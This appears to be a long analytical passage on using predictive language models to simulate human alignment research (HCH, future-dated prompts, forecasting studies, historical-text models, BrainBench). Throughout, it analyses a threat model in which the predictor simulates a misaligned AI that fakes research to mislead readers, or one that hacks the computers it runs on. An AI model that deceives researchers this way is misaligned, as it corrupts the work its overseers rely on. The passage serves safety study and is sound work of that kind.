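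Hubinger and colleagues advise against pasting the results of one run into the prompt for another so that the second predicted researcher can continue where the first one stopped. HCH depends on doing this, since the person has to read her copies' answers. The difficulty is that the predictor infers past events from its prompt, and a year of human research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Each further round makes the human explanation less likely, while the chance that a superintelligent AI faked all of the research stays about the same whatever the prompt contains. The model will therefore increasingly predict an AI.

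This can happen suddenly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model at first assigns odds of 10,000 to 1 that people wrote everything in the prompt rather than an AI faking it. Each time the user pastes in results that no real team could have produced so quickly, those odds fall by a factor of 20. The chance of a fake is then about 4 per cent after two rounds, 44 per cent after three and 94 per cent after four.

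Hubinger and colleagues note that the improbability can't grow forever, because the model will eventually attribute the research, correctly, to a predictor like itself. This is still dangerous, because the model may then be predicting the output of an untrustworthy predictor. They also worry that a model that isn't purely a predictor might choose early outputs that make its later predictions easier.

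Building HCH by training one level on another avoids the long prompt but has a similar problem, because the model learns from AI-written text and so has more reason to expect AI authors. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this problem rules out most methods of this kind. They think it might be solvable for some but are pessimistic overall.

That leaves separate runs on separate prompts, each of which is plausible for human authors. One run can predict researchers who propose a good way to divide the problem, so the user doesn't have to divide it alone. But separate runs only add researchers, and don't give any of them more time. Suppose that a project takes five years, including one year of steps that must follow each other, and that each run covers a month. Parallel runs could do the other four years' work all at once, but no run could get through more than a month of the sequence. Real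 researchers could read the results each month and write up what they had learned in their own words, so that the next prompt contained real human writing. The work would then go no faster than people can read, understand and write.

### The risk of taking many samples

Running the model many times creates a danger of its own. If each run has a probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is

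1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1 per cent, a single run looks fairly safe, but 500 runs have a 39 per cent chance of including at least one deceptive AI. On average, the first one appears after about 1/p runs, or 1,000 in this case.

The total risk is much lower if the runs share a single risk. Suppose the model assigns all its probability to one answer about whether the world it is predicting contains deceptive AIs, and only the user is unsure which answer. Then either every run predicts a deceptive AI or none does. If the user puts the chance of the bad case at 0.1 per cent, that is the total risk for 500 runs or 5,000. Hubinger and colleagues think very similar prompts might produce this kind of shared risk. If the model instead gives both answers some probability, the runs are more like independent draws, and the total risk grows with each one.

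They also suggest comparing several runs and taking the majority answer. With three independent runs for each of 500 questions, the chance that deceptive AIs form a majority on any question is only about 0.15 per cent. But this takes 1,500 runs, which raises the chance that at least one of them predicts a deceptive AI to 78 per cent. Voting therefore helps only if a deceptive output is harmless when it is outvoted. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it might not be, for example if the predicted AI tries to hack the computers that the model runs on. Voting also doesn't reduce a risk shared by all three runs, because they would go wrong together.

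Using similar prompts helps safety because it makes the runs more likely to share their risk. But it hurts performance because the runs also become more likely to make the same mistakes, and then a group adds little to what one member can do.

### Pooled forecasts

What a group adds is easiest to measure in forecasting, because probabilities are simple to combine and can be checked against what happened. Researchers usually use the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, with an outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

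How much pooling can help depends on how far the forecasters' errors go together. If each forecaster's errors average out to zero with variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

If forecasters' errors are independent (correlation r = 0), averaging ten forecasts cuts the squared error by 90 per cent. If r = 0.8, averaging ten cuts it by 18 per cent, and averaging infinitely many would cut it by only 20 per cent.

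The best-known early test is by Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they gave twelve language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a public forecasting tournament. They asked each model three times and took the median of all the answers. The models' median scored 0.20, against 0.19 for the median of the human forecasters in the tournament, which had 925 participants. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few questions the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

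GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, which was better than the crowd, and two other models also beat the crowd. Part of GPT-4's lead may be luck, since the study found no significant difference between GPT-4 and any model except the worst. Nobody could have been sure beforehand which model would do best, and a pooled forecast is useful when the user doesn't know which model to trust. But pooling mostly averaged the models' abilities and added little to them.

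Later results are mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the average of ten forecasts from its system was substantially better than one chosen at random. With a further statistical correction to the probabilities, the system matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament of forecasts about business ventures in which the best single model beat the pooled forecasts of the top three models, of all twenty, and of all the models and people together. *ForecastGym* (2026) pooled four models and roughly matched the best of them.

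Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gives the clearest case of a group that beat all its members. He asked fifteen models for the probability of statements taken from a prediction market where people bet play money on events. He used 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended, so that no model had seen the outcomes. The plain average of their forecasts scored 0.313 (lower is better), which is worse than always saying 50 per cent. He then fitted a weight for each model on 160 older questions, and the weighted combination scored 0.241, better than any single model.

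The weighted combination's score of 0.241 is barely better than 0.25. Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors. Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when those models gave an event a higher probability. He also found a formula with only two models that did almost as well, at 0.243. But this formula can only give probabilities between 27 and 73 per cent, so part of its advantage over the plain average must come from avoiding extreme forecasts. Avoiding extremes does not explain all of the improvement, because when given one true and one false statement, the weighted combination rated the true one higher 63 per cent of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance.

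The table compares simple pooling with the best single model and with people. Douven's row covers his larger set of 208 questions, and some of the outcomes may have been in some models' training data. The price in that row is from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended.

| Study | Pooled models | Best single model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues, median of 12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 (tournament) |
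| Douven, mean of 15 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.132 (market) |
| *ForecastGym*, median of 4 | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.176 (market) |

Pooled models matched volunteers in a tournament but did clearly worse than markets. Douven attributes the gap to traders with knowledge of a subject betting repeatedly and reacting to each other and to new information, while his models each gave one answer without seeing the others'. If he is right, the market's advantage comes largely from organizing work serially, which Hubinger and colleagues would be reluctant to let a predictor do. His models also couldn't search the internet, so part of the gap may be due to traders having information the models lacked.

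For HCH, the most relevant comparison is between groups of different models and groups of copies. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that a second forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of what a forecast from a different but similarly skilled model adds. When only five forecasts were allowed, spreading them over four models worked best. Even different models may not differ enough, since the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes from earlier work. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of a single model. A predictor's samples might be more varied than a chatbot's because it can imitate many different people. These studies didn't test that, and any error in the model's own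 understanding of the world would affect its predictions of every person.

Consulting others also takes skill. Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, but both would have done better by averaging their first forecast with the human median.

Some of these gains depended on known outcomes as well as prediction. Douven's weights for combining the group's members came from questions whose answers were already known. A team working on an unsolved problem has few such answers to learn from, and it can't average research plans as it can average probabilities.

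### The Virtual Lab

A group of simulated scientists has produced something closer to research. Stanford University (2025) describes a "virtual lab" whose task was to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The graduate student Kyle Swanson led the work with James Zou of Stanford and John Pak of the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, and they published it in *Nature* in July 2025.

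*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents with different roles. One acted as principal investigator, setting the agenda and summing up the discussions. Others acted as specialists, such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, and one acted as a critic, looking for errors. People wrote only about 1 per cent of the text, but they did the laboratory work.

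The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones. They built a pipeline from three existing programs. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, identified plausible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each candidate would fit the virus protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. The agents combined the results into one score and selected 92 designs. According to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, designing and running the pipeline took a few days.

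In the laboratory, bacteria produced more than 90 per cent of the designs as soluble proteins. Two designs had gained new binding abilities. One bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and the other bound to JN.1, unlike the nanobody it came from. Binding is an early step towards a treatment, and Kim and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that these designs neutralize the virus or are safe.

It is unclear whether this group beat its best member. Kim and colleagues report that teams of agents without specialist roles repeated themselves and often failed to agree on a workable strategy, and that the critics caught errors in code and reasoning. So organization mattered, but they compared two kinds of team, and a single agent with the same three programs might have done as well. Two successes in 92 are also hard to judge without knowing how many a human expert, or a random choice among plausible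 mutations, would have produced.

Much of the result came from software and laboratory tests outside the predicted conversation. The agents chose the strategy and wrote the code, which a good human team could also have done, though more slowly. The three programs estimated properties of proteins that no scientist can see by reading a sequence, and the laboratory tests identified the two designs that worked. This is a good reason to give a predicted team tools, but human teams can use the same tools.

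The agents also read and answered each other's contributions throughout. A pure predictor could safely imitate one such meeting, since people hold them often. To continue the work, the user would have to give the predictor the records of many meetings and a finished pipeline, all dated within the same few days. A good predictor would then start to assign a lower probability to people having written that material.

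## Predicting a paper written by a future researcher

If a prompt contains years of research all dated this week, a good predictor has evidence that people didn't write it. If the research is dated 2050 instead, people would have had time to do it. A later date also seems to answer the objection that people write only what they are able to write, since researchers in 2050 should be able to write things that nobody can write now. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of asking a model what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in 2050. The model would have to infer a plausible history of the years in between and predict what researchers would have written by then.

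A user can also keep the present date and condition the model on the outcome, for example with a news report that someone has solved the problem. Neither kind of prompt contains the solution, so the model must still be able to find it, just as it must when a user asks for a wiser author.

### What a model does with a future date

A predictor could continue a forum post dated 3 March 2050 by forecasting the research people will be publishing then. It could also treat the post as fiction, or as something written during its training period under a false date. In the last case, it would present today's research as work from 2050.

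Every document in the training data that carries the date 2050 is fictional or misdated, because the developers collected the data before then. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one document in 10⁷ falsely carries such a date, and that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10⁹ to the document it has to predict really being from 2050. It should then give the date only about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance isn't zero, because training data come from many years and developers often train an existing model further on newer text. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a model could therefore assign some probability to text written after its training data end.

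Tests by Hubinger and colleagues on OpenAI models from 2022 suggested that the models rarely made real forecasts. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present, even when explicitly told to write from a future date. When asked whether extracts from newspaper articles were authentic, text-davinci-002 often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections in years that had none, and one on snow in New York in July. The researchers conclude only tentatively that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They also dropped an example in which a future date had seemed to improve an answer, because further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

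In a newer test, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In 1960 there", varying the year, and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be a past form such as "was" or a present or future form such as "will". The year at which the past form stops being more likely is, in effect, the model's present. In 13 base models, it differed from the end of the training data by ten months on average. So a pure predictor does encode a present date, roughly where its training data end.

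Changing the year implied by a model's verbs proved difficult. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried naming a different current year in the system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's text. Across 351 target years, this changed the model's stated year 94.6 per cent of the time, but the year implied by its verbs only 1.7 per cent of the time. Further training on text with shifted years brought the implied year to the target in just one of eight models. A model given the date 2050 will therefore tend to write "2050" but describe 2030 as if it were still to come. The choice of a single verb is a narrow measure, though, and a realistic document with a date at the top might work better than an instruction.

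It can also be unclear which dates are in the future for a model. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the training cutoffs that developers give with those that models give when asked. Anthropic gives January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's answer was April 2024.

Even when a model forecasts the future, its output may look like text from its training period with a false date. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. The output alone doesn't show whether that was the model's best forecast or what a writer in 1930 would have said about 2026.

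Hubinger and colleagues think developers can probably train models to forecast. One way is to mark every training document with its true date and web address. A novelist who writes "2050" in the text can't change the marker. If one in 10¹¹ documents had a false marker, the model in the example above would treat a 2050 marker as genuine about 99 per cent of the time. Users could still enter false dates in the marker after training, as long as no false markers appeared in the training data.

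Researchers have tried such markers for other purposes. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) lists several projects that added timestamps to training data, starting with one from 2022. The markers may have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested training with metadata on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with metadata were worse at inferring a text's hidden structure from short prompts. With longer prompts, they inferred it about as well as other models and did better on downstream tasks. Prompts requesting research would be long and detailed, so the drawback might be small for them.

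The other way is to train on documents in order of date, so that the model always predicts a document written after the ones it has seen. This gives plenty of practice at forecasting the next day or week but very little at forecasting 25 years ahead. Larger gaps between the documents would give practice at longer forecasts but leave few examples. Hubinger and colleagues think a model that has learned to predict a minute ahead could learn to predict much further ahead, but they are less confident that it would do so without help.

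### Who wrote the answer

Even if a model treats the future date as real, it still has to infer who wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990, exceptional people had most likely played such a game, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine.

Something similar happened with ordinary prose. Given the title "The future of AI", text-davinci-002 wrote a few bland paragraphs. When Hubinger and colleagues then added "This article was written by", it continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words at the beginning of the article instead, it filled in the name Sophia. The quality of its own text may have made an AI author more likely, or perhaps only AI-written articles tend to end with such a line. The model's training also went beyond prediction, which could have biased it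 towards calling itself an AI.

For research, the worrying author is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It might publish an apparent solution in order to mislead the people who read it. Let h be the probability that people produce the text in the prompt's world, and a the probability that such an AI exists and produces it. Given that the text exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is

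a / (a + h).

Suppose the model assigns probability 10⁻⁶ to people solving the alignment problem this year, and 10⁻⁴ to a misaligned AI existing and publishing an apparent solution. If the user conditions on a solution appearing this year, the probability that the AI is the author is about 99 per cent. Now suppose the user asks for a partial result that people would reach with probability 10⁻², and that the AI's probability is still 10⁻⁴. The probability that the AI is the author falls to about 1 per cent, entirely because the user asked for a result that people are more likely to reach. This is why Hubinger and colleagues advise users never to ask for more than the model can deliver.

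This can happen even if the training data include no text by a misaligned AI. The model only needs to be able to work out that such an AI could exist and what it might do. The model doesn't have to be superhuman either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher trying their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice.

When the predicted author is an AI, the predictor's own ability limits the output, but the proposal was designed to avoid predicting AI authors.

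A later date doesn't necessarily help, because it gives both people and AIs more time. If people have a 1 in 10 chance of solving the problem by 2050 and a misaligned AI has a 3 in 10 chance of publishing an apparent solution by then, an apparent solution has a 75 per cent chance of being the AI's. Hubinger and colleagues see a deeper problem. If misaligned AIs are unlikely in the future, predicting the future is fairly safe, but the world was going to be fairly safe anyway, so the method is least needed. If they are likely, the model will often predict papers written by them, unless users can change these odds.

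### Near dates and worlds with slower AI progress

Keeping predictions short, as in the plan for many parallel runs, can change the odds, but this yields only a month of research instead of 25 years. Asking for a full solution within the month undoes the benefit, because people are even less likely to find one in a month than in a year. In the example, the chance that people find one falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁷, while the chance that a misaligned AI already exists stays the same.

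Hubinger and colleagues also suggest keeping the distant date and conditioning on events that would slow AI progress. These could include a disaster that destroys the factories that make computer chips, a sharp rise in the price of computing, or an "AI winter", when funding and interest decline. They also consider a nuclear war in which enough AI safety researchers survive to work for a long time without anyone building another AI. Researchers in these worlds would have more time, but they might lack the computing power for experiments, and after a nuclear war there would be far fewer of them.

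These scenarios also can't rule out an AI that already exists, since it could fake the news of a disaster along with the research. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the conditional is less probable than the existence of such an AI, the model should generally predict that the AI is responsible for it. No description of the future can avoid this problem, because the AI could have faked any description.

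The table illustrates the floor with invented numbers. We assume that the chance that a misaligned AI already exists is 1 in 10,000, and that such an AI can fake whatever the prompt contains. The chance of an AI winter is 1 in 20, and the chance that the chip factories are destroyed is 1 in 1,000. In either of the last two cases, nobody builds a powerful AI before 2050, and people have a 1 in 20 chance of solving the problem by then.

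| Prompt describes a solution by 2050 and | Chance that people are behind it | Chance that an AI is behind it | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 75% |
| an AI winter | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10,000 | 4% |
| destroyed chip factories | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 67% |

Both events stop AI progress completely in this example, but only the AI winter is probable enough to be useful. The destroyed factories bring the AI's share most of the way back to where it was.

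The floor also limits how much conditioning can improve the output. To keep the AI's share at 1 per cent in this example, the human explanation for the prompt must have a probability of about 1 in 100. By the earlier limit of 1/P(C), safe conditioning can then raise the chance of a good text at most a hundredfold. If the chance that such an AI already exists is 1 in 1,000, the limit falls to tenfold. Hubinger and colleagues think the chance of an existing AI could be quite high by the time a predictor powerful enough for the plan exists, if only because nobody can be sure what other AI companies have built.

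The relevant probabilities are the model's. A model with a good understanding of international politics might assign nuclear war a much lower probability than the user does, so a prompt that the user thought was safely above the floor would be below it. The user could first ask the model for its probabilities of future events. Hubinger and colleagues think getting these probabilities would be much harder for events in an imagined version of the present.

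The floor may be lower than in the table. If an AI could fake only a tenth of the prompts that people might use, the floor would be ten times lower. The model might also find a better human explanation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, given a surprisingly good solution now, it could infer that alignment research is further along than expected. That would raise h and reduce the AI's share.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider allowing an AI author but making it more likely to be trustworthy. A prompt could include reports that all the leading companies had adopted a particular safe way of building AI. But the user would need to know which way is safe, which is much of what the research was supposed to find out. They therefore treat this mainly as a backup.

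### Removing AI-written text

Developers could also remove everything written by AI from the training data. The data would still include human writing about AI systems, but the model would never have to predict text written by one. Hubinger and colleagues hope it might then learn that its "camera", the process that turns the world into training data, never captures text written by an AI. In principle, this would reduce capability only slightly because the model would still train on all the human text, including the most recent.

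In practice, filters make mistakes in both directions. *Chronologic* (2026) describes a detector trained to distinguish real passages from a past century from imitations by language models. It correctly classified about 88 per cent of new passages, and 90 per cent of imitations by models not used in its training. But *Chronologic* advises against relying heavily on this measure, because further training can easily make a model's imitations harder to detect.

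If a tenth of all pages are by AI, a filter that catches 90 per cent of AI pages and wrongly discards 10 per cent of human ones will keep 810 human pages and 10 AI pages out of every 1,000. About 1.2 per cent of what remains is then still by AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if any AI text gets through, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the data, so the model is unlikely to learn it. The AI pages that get through will also tend to be the ones most like human writing, which is how a deceptive AI would write.

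Even a perfect filter for AI-written text might not be enough, because a superintelligent AI could persuade people to write what it wanted, and the filter would let their text through. Hubinger and colleagues think this may be the fatal problem with the approach.

### Training only on older text

Developers can avoid the filter by training only on text from before AI systems wrote much. The floor then depends on how likely a superintelligent AI seemed at the end of the data, rather than how likely it is now. A model that took its own existence into account could still infer that people had since built a powerful AI. The main drawback is that the model never sees anything written later, including the research that a new result would have to build on.

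Training on everything and then asking about the past would avoid that drawback. But a model trained on text from 2022 has learned that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If the prompt reports one, the model may continue it as if it were fiction or as if a deceptive AI had tampered with the record.

It is also hard to keep a model from using what it has read. One prompt, quoted in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompts that give a modern model an earlier cutoff don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only through cause and effect. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that prompts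 alone did not make leading models write convincingly as people from the past. Further training on about 200 passages from the period, which cost $29.50, produced a similar style, but human readers could still tell the results from real texts.

Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text alone. The largest in early 2026 was apparently talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. To measure how using old text affected performance, they also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same design and the same amount of computation. On average talkie did worse than its twin, but the gap shrank by about half when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models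 were similar in basic language understanding and in handling numbers.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from bad scans. In separate tests, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would be far less capable than a research team.

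*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, an earlier cutoff and less data. Its training data was 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. It answered 43.3 per cent of easy school science questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, answered 77.4 per cent. On a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the modern model led by 30 percentage points. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the scenes in nineteenth-century prose, its lead fell to 14 points. So about half of that gap came from the language of the test rather than a lack of common sense.

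A training cutoff much later than 1913 can also avoid AI-written text. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mostly for financial research, with a different cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. A 2015 cutoff, for example, would keep much of the web and most of modern science, but it would exclude nearly all the research on the language models that a 2026 alignment team would be trying to make safe.

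### Can an old model make a later discovery?

Models with an early cutoff also allow a direct test of the reply about future papers, because we already know what came after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions and discoveries. Their examples include Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopying. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

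Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report that a model has anticipated a discovery of this kind. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie, using the penalty from training, in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise when they tested historical models, but not when they tested a modern one. This suggests that the cutoffs work and that the models predict little about later events, although descriptions of those events also contain new names and words that would be surprising to any model from 1930.

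The closest result to a discovery so far is in programming. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and larger models did slightly better. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie received a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the program that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus. No one had written a Python program in 1930, so these answers go beyond what the people who wrote the training text could have written, although the models got most of what they needed from the examples in the prompt.

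Any more impressive result could be due to leakage, meaning later text in the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing phrases that revealed a later date. They also avoided using modern AI systems to read the scans, because these sometimes inserted modern facts. Some later text got through anyway. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The Decoder nevertheless reports that talkie produced text doubting that a second world war would happen. A model can therefore contain later information without revealing it in a given answer.

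Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their texts, and tested for leaks directly. They asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. A strict score required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed score required only the correct information. The table shows results for the versions trained to answer questions.

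| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict / relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (larger question set) | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| talkie | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

The low leak rates may understate the leakage, because the models also recall few of the events that their training data should cover. If TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of the events before 1913, it may also recall only a fifth of the later events that leaked into its training data.

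Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM's training data, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that had started before 1913. The library catalogue could list such a series under the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter. This kind of leak is especially serious for a test of scientific discovery, because scientists publish in journals that run for decades. A journal founded in 1880 could have brought in the paper reporting the discovery that the model was supposed to make.

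GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, has versions meant for reasoning about physics. One of its training sequences ends with reinforcement learning for discovery, so the final model isn't a pure predictor. GPT-1900 also shows how easily later text can get into training data that is supposed to stop at a certain date. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and presents a cleaner version without it. The card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes extra training on physics texts from before 1905. That date excludes Einstein's first papers on relativity and on light as packets of energy, but the texts could include Max Planck's introduction of energy quanta in 1900 and Hendrik Lorentz's 1904 paper with the equations that special relativity uses. If this version produced something like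 either of Einstein's theories, someone would have to search its training data for Planck's and Lorentz's work before crediting it with a discovery.

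## Predicting experimental results that experts do not foresee

Writing up an experimental result is easier than deriving relativity, as Einstein did, because scientists only have to record what they saw. A model that predicts scientific text has to predict the result without seeing it, so it might forecast experiments better than the scientists who run them.

### Two prompts about Venus

Cunningham imagines two prompts for a model that has read many astronomical observations. The first is the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" and the second is the unfinished sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Suppose the observations follow a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. The model should ignore the cycle when continuing the first prompt, because it has to predict what an astronomer believes, but use it when continuing the second, because there it has to predict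 what the astronomer saw.

Suppose the astronomers' tables put Venus at 40 degrees, while the cycle puts it at 43. A good predictor should answer the question with 40 and complete the report with 43. If someone asks whether the data contain an undiscovered pattern, it should reply, as an astronomer would, that there is no known pattern. Cunningham suggests asking the model for many observations and mapping them, which might make the pattern easier for people to see.

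His example is hypothetical, and the second prompt has two weaknesses in practice. If the date is in the future, the model may treat the sentence as fiction, as it may with a future-dated paper. People also choose which observations to publish. If 10 per cent of trials of a certain kind of drug succeed, and journals publish 90 per cent of the successes but only 20 per cent of the failures, then 1,000 trials lead to 90 published successes and 180 published failures. An accurate predictor of published papers will then report success a third of the time, more than three times the true rate.

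### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing the second prompt. Its test, BrainBench, uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, such as a decrease where the original reported an increase. The task is to pick the original, so guessing would be right half the time.

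The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4 per cent. They averaged 66.2 per cent on the fifth of answers where they rated their own expertise highest. The language models averaged 81.4 per cent, and each beat the experts' overall average.

The models didn't have to say which version was right. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each version was to a model, using its perplexity:

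PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens of the abstract. The expression inside the brackets is the average training penalty per token. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Since both versions have the same background and methods, the choice depends mainly on which result the model finds more likely given them. The model is in effect completing a report, as in Cunningham's second prompt.

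BrainBench is also good evidence about pure predictors. Base models did better than versions of the same models trained further for conversation, and Luo and colleagues suspect that this further training impairs scientific inference. When they gave one base model more prediction training, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, its accuracy rose by 3 per cent.

The researchers checked in several ways whether the models had already read the abstracts. Text that is hard to compress but unsurprising to a model is probably memorised. Unlike the Gettysburg Address, the BrainBench abstracts didn't fit this pattern. But scientific articles known to be in some models' training data didn't clearly fit it either, so this check could easily miss an abstract that a model had read once. Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones,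 and a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without preprints or the test abstracts, also beat the experts.

A more serious problem is that scientists write their abstracts after they know the results, and may choose the background to suit the findings. A model could pick up on that without being able to forecast the experiment. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they do use the rest of the abstract, but they could be using it either to forecast the results or to detect which results the background was written to suit. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text, which read the results before the methods, also excelled at BrainBench. This is partly to be expected, because a perfect predictor would give a whole text the same probability in either direction. But it suggests that BrainBench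 measures how well the parts of a finished abstract fit together, and someone planning an experiment has no finished abstract.

The result meets Cunningham's weak standard, because the models beat the average expert, but it doesn't show whether they would beat the best expert or a group. If experts who are each right 63.4 per cent of the time made independent errors on equally hard questions, a majority vote of eleven would be right 82 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the models. The super-strong standard is nearly impossible to meet on questions with two options, because even if five people answered by tossing coins, at least one would be right 97 per cent of the time.

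### Predicting which research idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) argue that BrainBench is too easy. They gave models descriptions of two competing AI research ideas, without the results, and asked which idea would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be, for example, two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. In each of the test's 1,585 pairs, at least one idea appeared after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended. The system could search only for earlier papers.

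GPT-4.1 was right 51.9 per cent of the time before any special training, and 77 per cent of the time after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and their outcomes. The extra training taught the model to predict recorded results, which is close to pure prediction, although GPT-4.1 had already had other kinds of training.

The first figure probably understates GPT-4.1's knowledge. Each model was tested on every pair in both orders, and conflicting answers counted as wrong, so a model that answered at random each time would score only 25 per cent. Even so, the improvement is large and suggests that a model can contain much of the relevant knowledge without using it when someone simply asks for an opinion.

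For the human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs, with five researchers for each of five topics. The table converts the percentages into numbers of pairs.

| Forecaster | Correct pairs out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4% |

On these numbers, the system meets the weak, medium and strong standards. Its lead over the best experts is only two pairs, which could easily be luck, though the researchers chose the best expert for each topic after seeing the scores, which inflates the human score. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and people deciding whether to spend six months on an idea would presumably think for longer.

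The experts' majority vote was no more accurate than chance, although individual experts agreed with the majority 75 per cent of the time. Their errors seem to have been correlated, as when chess players make the same tempting mistake. In a separate comparison, mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled the experts but not the system.

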